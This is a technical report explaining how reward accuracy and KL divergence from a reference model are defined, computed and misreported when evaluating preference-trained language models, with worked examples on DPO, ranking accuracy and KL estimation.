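# Reward accuracy and KL divergence from a reference model as measures of aligned language models

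## What the two measures are and why they are used together

Developers adjust language models to human preferences in a later stage of training. Researchers often judge the result by reward accuracy and KL divergence. Reward accuracy is the share of human comparisons in which a score computed from the tuned model's own probabilities ranks the preferred response higher. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the tuned model has moved from a reference model, which is usually the same model before preference training. High reward accuracy with low KL divergence suggests that the model has learned the preferences and otherwise changed little.

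### A language model as a distribution over responses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one of them, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the response ends. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.09. Long responses have very small probabilities, so the formulas below use logarithms. For any prompt x, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses y, usually written π(y | x). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the model this way and calls it a policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that gives probabilities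 to actions.

The first stage of training, on a very large body of text, produces a model that continues whatever text it receives. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), such a model might follow a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to make those responses more probable, token by token. The fine-tuned model is normally both the starting point for preference training and the reference model, written ref(y | x) in the formulas below.

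### From human comparisons to a reward

People find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a good one. Preference training therefore uses preference pairs, each a prompt with two responses, one marked preferred and the other rejected. The amount of data is modest by the field's standards. To train InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning and 33,000 for comparisons.

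Human choices are noisy. When Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, compared summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. The standard method treats each choice as partly a matter of chance. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, every response has a hidden reward r, and the rewards fix the odds:

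P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Two responses with equal rewards are each preferred half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding 5 to both rewards doesn't change the probabilities.

A reward model estimates these hidden rewards. It is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra part that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it until the Bradley–Terry formula gives high probability to the choices people made. The trained reward model can score any response, but its scores for kinds of response that no one compared are extrapolations.

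### The training objective and its solution

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards the responses that scored well. The most common algorithm in the early work was proximal policy optimization (PPO). Pursuing reward alone goes wrong, and Ziegler and colleagues warned that it would lead to incoherent text. They and their successors therefore maximise a reward with a penalty attached:

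expected reward − β × KL(policy || reference)

Expected reward is the average reward-model score of the responses that the policy generates. The KL term is the average, over those same responses, of log(π(y | x) / ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to every response, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that the reference model would rarely produce. This is reverse KL, which takes the policy as its first argument, and it is what people in the field usually mean by "KL".

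KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. Ziegler and colleagues steered one set of models to a KL divergence of 10 nats from the reference model. At that distance, the policy gives its own responses, on geometric average, about 22,000 times the probability that the reference model gives them. The responses were 24 tokens long, so the factor per token is only about 1.5.

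The coefficient beta (β) sets how strongly training penalizes KL divergence from the reference model. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a small one leaves more room to increase reward. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, and for some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a target divergence. Some papers call this coefficient λ.

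The objective has an exact solution. Suppose that the policy is already the best possible. Moving a sliver of probability from one response to another then cannot improve the objective, which means that r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / ref(y | x)) must have the same value for every response to a given prompt. Solving for π gives

π(y | x) = ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reaches the same formula by setting a derivative to zero and normalising. In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by exp(reward/β) and rescales. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, interprets this as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence that updates it.

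A made-up prompt with only three possible responses illustrates the formula. Responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

| | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Expected reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.26 |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 1.56 | 0.92 |
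| Best policy, β = 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 1.93 | 1.95 |

As β falls, expected reward and KL divergence rise together, and each further gain in reward requires more divergence. The first half point of reward adds about a quarter of a nat, while the last step adds a whole nat for less than 0.4 points of reward. A fourth response with zero probability under the reference model would stay at zero however high its reward. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) makes the general point that the solution only reweights responses the reference model already supports.

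Actual training only approximates the formula. Ziegler and colleagues tested a small model with a known reward and estimated the best reward attainable at each KL divergence. After training on two million continuations, their policies fell well short of that reward, but longer training closed most of the gap.

### The implicit reward

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the solution round. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

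r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so the term cancels. What remains is the implicit reward:

implicit reward = β log(π(y | x) / ref(y | x))

The implicit reward is positive for a response that is more probable than it was under the reference model and negative for one that is less probable. In the table's row for β = 1, the three implicit rewards are −0.84, 0.16 and 1.16, which are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2, each minus 0.84.

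Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts the implicit rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy until the formula gives high probability to the human choices. It uses no separate reward model, and the policy doesn't have to generate text during training. Reward accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. Computing it during DPO training takes little extra computation, and the sample code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does so in one line alongside the DPO loss. Anyone with the probabilities from the policy and the reference model can also compute reward accuracy for a policy trained another way, such as by RLHF.

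### What each number stands for

Reward accuracy stands for preferences learned. KL divergence has to stand for two things at once.

The older reason for using the two measures together is to guard against an unreliable reward model. Stiennon and colleagues used a KL penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model had seen in training. When its outputs are very different from those, a policy can produce text that the reward model scores highly but people dislike, which is called overoptimisation. Rafailov and colleagues gave much the same reasons for the penalty.

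The other is the preservation of general ability. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, use KL divergence as a proxy for both lost capabilities and overoptimisation. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, describe it as a proxy for how much of the base model's general capability remains. Some authors go further and treat the proxy as evidence. *SAVeR²* (2026), on safety training for reasoning models, reports high KL divergence on safety prompts and low KL divergence on general ones. It concludes from the low figure that training had little effect on general reasoning and so preserved performance.

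This second reading is weaker. The argument about the reward model concerns distance directly, since there is no reason to expect a reward model trained on one range of text to be accurate outside it. The argument about ability also assumes that a model whose probabilities changed little can still do what it could do before, which the objective does not guarantee. Stiennon and colleagues did not list preserving ability among the penalty's purposes. Ziegler and colleagues did rely on the penalty to keep text coherent and on topic, but that is a much narrower goal than keeping a model good at arithmetic or translation.

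Optimising more strongly for reward normally moves the policy further from the reference model, as the table shows. Mudgal and colleagues call high reward and low divergence conflicting goals. (Their λ multiplies the reward instead of the penalty, so a larger λ means more movement, the opposite of β.) Lambert writes of a "KL budget" that training has to use well. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported that reward rose approximately with the square root of KL divergence during RLHF, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times the divergence. This relation is a rule of thumb. Monteiro Paes and colleagues have since proved that the best policy's gain in reward equals β times the sum of the KL divergences between it and the reference model in both directions, which need not follow a square root.

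Reward and KL divergence trade off against each other, so either is easy to improve alone. An unchanged copy of the reference model has a KL divergence of zero, and a policy trained with almost no KL penalty can reach a very high reward-model score. Rafailov and colleagues argued for comparing methods on both measures, because a slightly higher reward at a much higher KL divergence is not necessarily an improvement.

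### How the two came to appear together

Researchers used reward and KL divergence together before DPO. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained networks to compose melodies and propose drug-like molecules, and penalised KL divergence from a frozen copy of the original network so that the new rewards would not overwrite what it had learned from data. Ziegler and colleagues applied this approach to language models in 2019 and plotted reward against KL divergence. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues drew a similar plot with human judgements on the vertical axis; as they relaxed the penalty, the judgements first improved and then declined. Rafailov and colleagues used the plot in 2023 to show how well DPO optimises. The task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier provided the true reward. Across 22 training runs with different methods and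 settings, they measured the policy after every 100 training steps, and DPO gave the highest expected reward at every KL divergence. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) plots reward-model score against distance from the fine-tuned model for a range of penalties, and in 2026 Monteiro Paes and colleagues described higher expected reward at a fixed KL budget as the typical measure of progress.

### One name for several quantities

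Most of those plots show expected reward on the vertical axis, not reward accuracy. Expected reward depends on text that the policy generates, while reward accuracy depends on pairs collected beforehand, so a policy can do well on one and badly on the other.

The word "accuracy" also has several meanings. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses "contextual preference accuracy" for what is essentially reward accuracy, with half credit for ties. In *ABC-Align* (2026), "preference accuracy" refers to the predictions of a separately learned reward. Stiennon and colleagues also report the accuracy of a reward model, which is a property of the scorer and not of the policy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) uses ranking accuracy, which measures whether the policy itself gives the preferred response the higher probability.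 The table shows that reward accuracy and ranking accuracy can disagree. At β = 1, the best policy's implicit reward is higher for C than for B, but the policy still produces B more often. A pair that marks C as preferred to B therefore counts as correct for reward accuracy and wrong for ranking accuracy.

Neither these quantities nor KL divergence is measured by giving the model problems and checking its answers. Preference training can make a model worse at solving such problems. Ouyang and colleagues found that their models got worse during RLHF on public tests that included reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, and called the loss an "alignment tax". More recently, Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a small model with a variant of DPO. As the gap between the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected responses kept widening, accuracy held steady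 on one task and fell by 30 points on another. This raises the question of whether both measures can look good when a model has become less capable.

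## Measuring reward accuracy

Besides reward accuracy and ranking accuracy, papers on preference training report reward-model accuracy, expected reward and win rate. These five measures differ in which responses they use and in what scores those responses.

### Five quantities

The three accuracies all use stored preference pairs, so no model has to generate text. To find reward accuracy, for example, an evaluator runs the policy and the reference model over both responses in each pair, sums the token log-probabilities, and compares the implicit rewards.

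Measuring expected reward or win rate requires the policy to generate new responses to a set of prompts. A reward model scores these responses to estimate expected reward, while a judge compares them with responses from another source to estimate win rate.

| Quantity | Responses | Scorer | What the number reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward accuracy | Stored pairs | Policy and reference model | Share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward |
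| Ranking accuracy | Stored pairs | Policy alone | Share in which the preferred response has the higher probability |
| Reward-model accuracy | Stored pairs | Separate reward model | Share in which the preferred response has the higher score |
| Expected reward | Fresh, from the policy | Separate reward model | Average score |
| Win rate | Fresh, from the policy, plus an opponent's | Human or model judge | Share of comparisons that the policy wins |

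A win rate means little unless the opponent and the judge are known. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and reported that the best one won nearly 80% of its comparisons with human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-3.5. Two of the smallest models reached a higher training reward than the other runs of that size but won less than 20% of their comparisons, and some of their summaries ran the words together without spaces.

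Papers also mix reward accuracy with ranking accuracy. *Reward Auditor* (2025), a paper on testing reward models under perturbed conditions, sets the reference model's probability to 1 for every response when that model is unavailable. The implicit reward then depends only on the policy, so reward accuracy becomes ranking accuracy. *AgenticGen* (2026), a paper on a system that produces video advertisements, reports both measures in one table. It computes the DPO policy's 57.41% from implicit rewards, but the 50.18% for the model before DPO from plain probabilities. The model before DPO is the reference model, so its implicit rewards are all zero and can't rank anything. The table's seven-point gain therefore compares two different quantities. Using ranking accuracy for both models would have made the comparison fair.

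### A worked pair

Suppose that β is 0.1 and that the two models give the responses in one pair the following log-probabilities.

| | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −120 | −100 |
| Policy | −118 | −110 |
| Change | +2 | −10 |
| Implicit reward (0.1 × change) | 0.2 | −1.0 |

The margin between the implicit rewards is 0.1 × (2 + 10) = 1.2. It is positive, so the pair counts as correct for reward accuracy. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a margin of 1.2 corresponds to a 77% chance that a person chooses the preferred response.

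The policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability. The gap of 8 in log-probability makes it about 3,000 times as probable as the preferred one, so the pair counts as wrong for ranking accuracy. Under the reference model, it was about 485 million times as probable. Reward accuracy counts the pair as correct because training reduced this factor, even though it did not reverse the order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, by Chen, Malladi and colleagues, draws this distinction and argues that ranking accuracy matters more in practice, because users receive text drawn from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference model. However, the paper does not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

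A pair can be correct even if the preferred response becomes less probable. If the policy's log-probabilities were −125 and −115, both responses would be less probable than under the reference model, but the margin would still be 0.1 × (−5 + 15) = 1.0. When Huang and colleagues trained summarisers with DPO, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected responses generally fell.

### What training software records

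Many researchers train with TRL, a software library from the company Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page lists what the library records:

- `rewards/accuracies` is reward accuracy.
- `rewards/margins` is the average difference between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses.
- `rewards/chosen` and `rewards/rejected` are the average implicit rewards themselves.
- `logps/chosen` and `logps/rejected` are the policy's average log-probabilities.

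If `rewards/chosen` is negative and falling while `rewards/accuracies` rises, the policy is lowering the probability of preferred responses and lowering that of rejected responses even more. The logged metrics don't include ranking accuracy, which is the share of pairs where the policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Calculating it requires the log-probabilities for each pair, because the two averages don't show which pairs are in the right order.

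TRL uses the model at the start of the DPO run as the reference model unless the user supplies another. After a second round of DPO, `rewards/accuracies` therefore reflects only the changes made in that round.

Reward margins need more care than accuracies because a scaling error changes the margin but not the accuracy, which depends only on which reward is higher. The sample log in Thinking Machines' *dpo guide*, which documents another training tool, shows average rewards of 0.0536 for preferred responses and 0.0322 for rejected ones. The difference is 0.0215, but the log lists the margin as 0.0021, a tenth of that. Multiplying by a β of 0.1 one time too many would explain the discrepancy.

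### Choices that change the result

Accuracy on training pairs shows how well the policy fitted the choices it trained on, and a figure from a training log may be computed on those pairs. To find out whether the policy learned preferences that generalise, an evaluator needs pairs that were not used to train the model or to choose which version to keep. Held-out pairs also vary in difficulty. In the summarisation data that Huang and colleagues used, the training pairs came from 47 combinations of summary-writing models and the validation pairs from 241, so the validation set included many kinds of comparison that training had not covered.

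Every additional token lowers the probability of a whole response, which puts long responses at a disadvantage in ranking accuracy. Dividing by the reference model's probability removes much of this effect from reward accuracy, though differences between the models can still accumulate over a long response. Some evaluators therefore divide each response's total log-ratio between policy and reference model by its number of tokens, which can reverse the result. For example, a preferred response of 100 tokens might have a total of −10, and a rejected response of 20 tokens a total of −6. The rejected response has the higher total, but the preferred response has the higher average per token (−0.1 against −0.3). Standard DPO trains on totals, so totals are the natural choice for evaluating a standard DPO policy. TRL also offers a version of the loss that uses averages.

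**Ties.** Before the first training step, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero. TRL counts a pair as correct only if the preferred response scores strictly higher, so reward accuracy starts at 0%. Evaluators who give half credit for ties would report 50%. Exact ties in reward soon become rare, but human raters can still be evenly split on a pair. When Chen and colleagues included such pairs, they credited a policy only if its probabilities for the two responses were nearly equal. Including these pairs lowered Zephyr-7B-DPO's length-normalised ranking accuracy from 54% to 42%.

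**Label noise.** Wrong labels pull measured accuracy towards 50%. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a policy that orders 80% of pairs correctly will appear to order 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of them correctly. Disagreement between labelers also limits the accuracy a scorer can expect to reach. Stiennon and colleagues' researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. If every pair was equally hard, a single label would match the majority view about 84% of the time, and no scorer could expect to do better against single labels. If they were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the limit would be 73%. A reward accuracy of 70% could therefore be close to the best possible on one dataset and mediocre on another.

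The accuracy of the reward models that Huang and colleagues trained varied greatly with the labels. The smallest model's accuracy ranged from 51% on one batch of annotations to 77% on another. The largest model's accuracy was 80% on pairs with a confidence rating of 1, 58% on pairs rated 6 and 77% on pairs rated 9. Huang and colleagues took 1 to mean very low confidence and could not explain the high accuracy at that rating. The pattern would make sense if 1 and 9 marked strong preferences for opposite summaries, which would also be consistent with the absence of any results at 5.

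**Sample size.** An accuracy of 65% on 500 pairs has a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 500), or 2.1 points, and a 95% interval of about ±4 points. Narrowing the interval to ±1 point would take nearly 9,000 pairs. These figures assume independent pairs, so the interval is wider when many pairs share a prompt.

Testing two policies on the same pairs gives a more precise comparison, because only the pairs on which they differ matter. Suppose policy A alone is right on 40 of 500 pairs and policy B alone is right on 25. A leads by 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about ±3.1 points, so the lead could still be due to chance.

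### Why the size of the margin drops out

Reward accuracy counts a pair as correct if the reward margin is positive and incorrect if it is negative. It ignores the size of the margin, so two policies can have the same accuracy even if one separates the preferred and rejected responses much more widely than the other.

| | Correct pairs | Incorrect pairs | Reward accuracy | Average DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
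| Policy A | 70, each with a margin of 0.01 | 30, each with a margin of −3 | 70% | 1.40 |
| Policy B | 65, each with a margin of 3 | 35, each with a margin of −0.01 | 65% | 0.28 |

The DPO loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the human choice, so lower is better. An untrained policy, whose margins are all zero, has a loss of 0.69. Policy A has the higher accuracy, but its loss is twice that of the untrained policy because its few errors are large.

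Reward accuracy counts only the sign of each margin, so a handful of extreme pairs cannot dominate it as they can an average margin. Margins also grow in proportion to β, so the same policy may have a margin of 2 in one paper and 0.5 in another. Accuracy is the same for every positive β an evaluator uses in the formula, although the β used in training does affect the policy itself.

A calibration check uses the size of the difference between two rewards, which accuracy ignores. The evaluator puts the two responses in each pair in random order, converts the difference between their rewards into a predicted probability that people preferred the first, and groups the pairs by that probability. Among pairs with predictions near 80%, people should have preferred the first response about 80% of the time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes code that sorts predictions into ten such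 groups. Huang and colleagues ran a similar check on their separate reward models. Accuracy rose with the difference in scores, as it should, but the predicted probabilities didn't match the observed ones well.

### Ranking accuracy in well-known models

In 2024 Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy for several open models that developers had tuned on preferences, including Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO. On most of the common preference datasets it was below 60%. They compared these results with an idealised ranking accuracy, which is what a policy would achieve if it optimised the DPO or RLHF objective perfectly on the true human preferences. If a share α of raters prefers one response, the ideal policy π* satisfies

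π*(preferred) / π*(rejected) = [ref(preferred) / ref(rejected)] × (α / (1 − α))^(1/β)

The ideal policy ranks the pair correctly when the right-hand side is greater than 1. In the worked pair, the reference model's ratio is e⁻²⁰ and 1/β is 10, so α / (1 − α) must exceed e², or about 7.4, which means that more than 88% of raters must favour the preferred response. If only 80% favoured it, the rejected response would still be more probable after perfect training, because the KL penalty would outweigh the preference. If β were 0.01, a 55% majority would be enough.

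The idealised figures below are medians over five values of β, from 0.01 to 10, because the β used in training was often unknown. The test pairs came from the Alpaca Farm dataset, which records four raters' votes on each pair.

| Model | Ranking accuracy | Idealised | Length-normalised ranking accuracy | Idealised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
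| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The gaps range from 19 to 59 percentage points. To find out where they come from, Chen and colleagues trained models with DPO and followed individual training pairs. In a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the loss kept falling, but mostly because margins widened on pairs the model already ranked correctly. When validation loss reached its minimum, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the reference model had ranked wrongly.

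The loss can fall a long way without changing a pair's ranking, which flips only when the margin exceeds β times the reference model's log-ratio in favour of the rejected response. For the worked pair this threshold is 0.1 × 20 = 2, which corresponds to a loss of 0.13. The loss starts at 0.69 and has fallen to 0.26 when the margin is 1.2, so most of the possible improvement comes before the ranking changes. Some real pairs are far harder to flip. In one, the preferred response was a long paragraph of advice on choosing a VPN service and the rejected response was "You're welcome." The reference model's log-ratio in favour of the short reply was 458.

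That example also suggests that low ranking accuracy partly reflects length. Normalising for length raised the four models' accuracy from about 41% to about 54%, although Chen and colleagues caution that it was unclear how to generate text from length-normalised probabilities. The idealised figures are probably too high, because the calculation treated a preference as almost certain, at about 99.9%, when all four raters agreed. If only 80% of people hold a view, four raters will still all choose it 41% of the time.

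The results also vary by dataset. On Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise, a set of machine-generated answers, the same four models scored between 75% and 80% without length normalisation. They scored below 4% on UltraFeedback, a large dataset of AI-labelled preferences, but there a model had to put four responses in exactly the right order. Random ordering would succeed about 4% of the time.

### Implicit and explicit reward models on unseen data

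Reward accuracy on held-out pairs is computed by using the policy and its reference model together to score responses. Researchers call this scorer an implicit reward model and a separately trained one an explicit reward model. Both can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss, so comparing their accuracies shows how much of a low reward accuracy comes from the scoring method rather than the data.

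Two studies from 2024 favoured explicit reward models over implicit ones. Lin, Seto and colleagues, in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds on chat, instruction and summarisation data, using models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The two kinds were equally accurate on new pairs from the same source. On pairs from other sources, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons, and the implicit model was 3 points less accurate on average and 7 points at worst. Huang and colleagues found that implicit reward models had lower validation accuracy at all three model sizes. Their validation set had many unfamiliar combinations of summary writers, so their result is consistent with that of Lin, Seto and colleagues.

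One proposed explanation for why language models make poor implicit reward models is that they must learn to produce good responses as well as recognise them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. On new networks, the implicit reward model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, yet it could not generate a single valid route. Near-perfect reward accuracy therefore did not require the ability to produce correct responses.

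Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to implicit reward models' greater sensitivity to wording. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings, whereas an implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Raising the probability of one phrasing can lower the probability of another that means the same thing, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one. In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model to prefer a few hand-written statements of agreement to statements of disagreement. Both were perfectly accurate on the original statements. On reworded statements, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%, meaning they ranked nearly every pair backwards.

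The effect was smaller in realistic data and reversed when the subject changed. The accuracies below are averages over six language models trained on UltraFeedback.

| Test pairs | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, with responses reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

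The implicit models did better in the last row, which complicates the conclusion of the 2024 studies. Lin and colleagues' main comparisons covered shifts between datasets of chat, instructions and summaries, but not mathematics or code. Razin and colleagues do not explain why the implicit models did better. When they trained on mathematics instead and tested on chat and code, both kinds of model had accuracy close to chance.

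*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models can adapt to different preferences. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in different styles, then wrote prompts that each made a different response the best one. For instance, a terse legal definition of armed robbery suits a request for precise wording but not a safety talk for teenagers. The most accurate of 24 reward models ordered 69.97% of pairs correctly. The highest accuracy for picking the best of all four responses was 49.27%, compared with 25% for guessing.

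RMGAP evaluates an explicit and an implicit reward model from the Tulu 3 family, both built on the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The explicit model ordered 62.68% of pairs correctly and the implicit one 55.38%. When choosing among four responses, they scored 39.26% and 31.07%. The gap that researchers found in 2024 therefore also appears on this newer test, though both models date from 2024. The test is also narrow, because its prompts and responses are synthetic and the responses differ in style but not in correctness. Zhou and Li did not examine whether a reward model that scores well on it produces a better policy.

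## Measuring KL divergence from the reference model

Measuring reverse KL requires new responses from the policy, whereas reward accuracy needs only stored preference pairs. The KL value is nearly always an estimate because, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) explain in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, an exact calculation would have to sum over infinitely many possible responses.

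### Reverse and forward KL

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of the two models matters. Reverse KL averages log(π(y | x) / ref(y | x)) over the policy's responses. Forward KL swaps the two models:

forward KL = KL(reference || policy) = average of log(ref(y | x) / π(y | x)) over responses from the reference model

A made-up prompt with three possible responses shows what each one penalises.

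| | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy that drops B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| Policy that adds C | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.32 |

The first policy has almost stopped giving response B, which made up nearly half of the reference model's output. B contributes little to reverse KL, which averages over the policy's own responses, because only 1% of them are now B. Forward KL averages over the reference model's responses, 49% of which are B, and each of those contributes log 49, or 3.9 nats. The second policy still gives A and B but produces C 31 times as often as the reference model does. Reverse KL penalises this heavily and forward KL only lightly.

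The two directions therefore rank the policies differently by how far they have moved. In the extreme case, a policy that always answers A has a reverse KL of log 2, or 0.69 nats, and an infinite forward KL. A policy that sometimes gives a response with zero probability under the reference model has an infinite reverse KL. A low reverse KL thus limits how much text a policy produces that is unlikely under the reference model, but the policy may have lost much of what the reference model could produce. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both directions on a mathematics model and found that a stronger penalty reduced reverse KL much faster than forward KL.

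The choice between reverse and forward KL matters little when the policy is close to the reference model. *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows that both then equal about half the variance of the log-ratio, log(π/ref). For the best policies in the first section's example, reverse and forward KL are 0.26 and 0.24 nats at β = 1, but 1.95 and 3.37 nats at β = 0.25.

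Papers do not use the names "forward" and "reverse" consistently. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call KL(reference || policy) the reverse divergence, while this report calls it the forward divergence. The safest way to tell which divergence a paper means is to check which model generated the responses.

### From prompts to a number

Measuring reverse KL takes four steps:

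1. Choose a set of prompts.
2. Draw one or more responses to each prompt from the policy.
3. Run both models over each response and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens.
4. Subtract the reference model's total from the policy's, then average over the responses to each prompt and over the prompts.

For forward KL, the reference model generates the responses and the subtraction runs the other way.

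The measured KL divergence can depend heavily on the choice of prompts, since a policy may have changed a lot on one kind of request and hardly at all on another. Sampling more responses makes the estimate more precise. If the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 6 nats, 400 independent responses give a standard error of 0.3 nats.

Estimating the KL divergence requires new responses sampled from the trained model, not stored ones. Dividing the average `rewards/chosen` in a DPO log by β gives the average log-ratio on preferred responses. People or other models may have written those responses, so the result is not a KL divergence and can even be negative.

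Temperature is a sampling setting that changes the probabilities from which a program draws tokens. Values below 1 favour the more probable tokens, and values above 1 make the probabilities more even. Suppose the only possible responses are "yes" and "no", and the policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 while the reference model gives it 0.5. At a temperature of 1, the reverse KL is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4 = 0.19 nats. At a temperature of 0.5, the policy's probability of "yes" rises to 0.94 while the reference model's stays at 0.5, and the reverse KL is 0.47 nats. An evaluator who samples at 0.5 but scores the responses with the original probabilities gets 0.39 nats, which is not the KL divergence at either temperature.

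Programs built for fast text generation and programs built for training can assign different probabilities to the same text, even with identical model parameters. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) attributes this to differences in sampling settings, numerical precision and low-level code. Taking the policy's probabilities from one program and the reference model's from another would add this discrepancy to the KL estimate. Scoring both models with the same program avoids the problem. An evaluator can check the procedure by running it with the reference model in place of the policy, which should give an estimate of zero.

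### Whole responses and single tokens

The probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum with one term per token. Here is a response of three tokens:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's probability | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Reference model's probability | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.108 |
| Log-ratio | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.92 |

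The same holds for the divergence itself. Tang and Munos write the KL divergence over whole responses as

KL(policy || reference) = average over the policy's responses of Σₜ KL(π(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) || ref(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁))

Each term compares the two models' probabilities for the next token, given the same prompt and the same text so far. A KL divergence cannot be negative, although a single log-ratio can, so each further token adds to the expected total or leaves it unchanged. A policy that diverges by 0.02 nats per token has a total of 4 nats on 200-token responses and 8 nats on 400-token responses. If preference training makes a policy write longer responses, its sequence-level KL can double even if its per-token divergence does not increase.

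Some papers report the KL divergence summed over the whole response, and others divide it by the response's length. The two figures can't be compared without knowing how long the responses were. Ziegler and colleagues' 10 nats on 24-token continuations comes to 0.42 nats per token. On 500-token responses, the same total would be 0.02 nats per token.

Even per-token figures can differ depending on the averaging method. Suppose one response has 10 tokens and a total of 5 nats, and another has 1,000 tokens and a total of 10 nats. Dividing each total by its own length and averaging the results gives 0.255 nats per token. Dividing the combined 15 nats by the combined 1,010 tokens gives 0.015 nats per token. For the same two responses, the sequence-level average is 7.5 nats.

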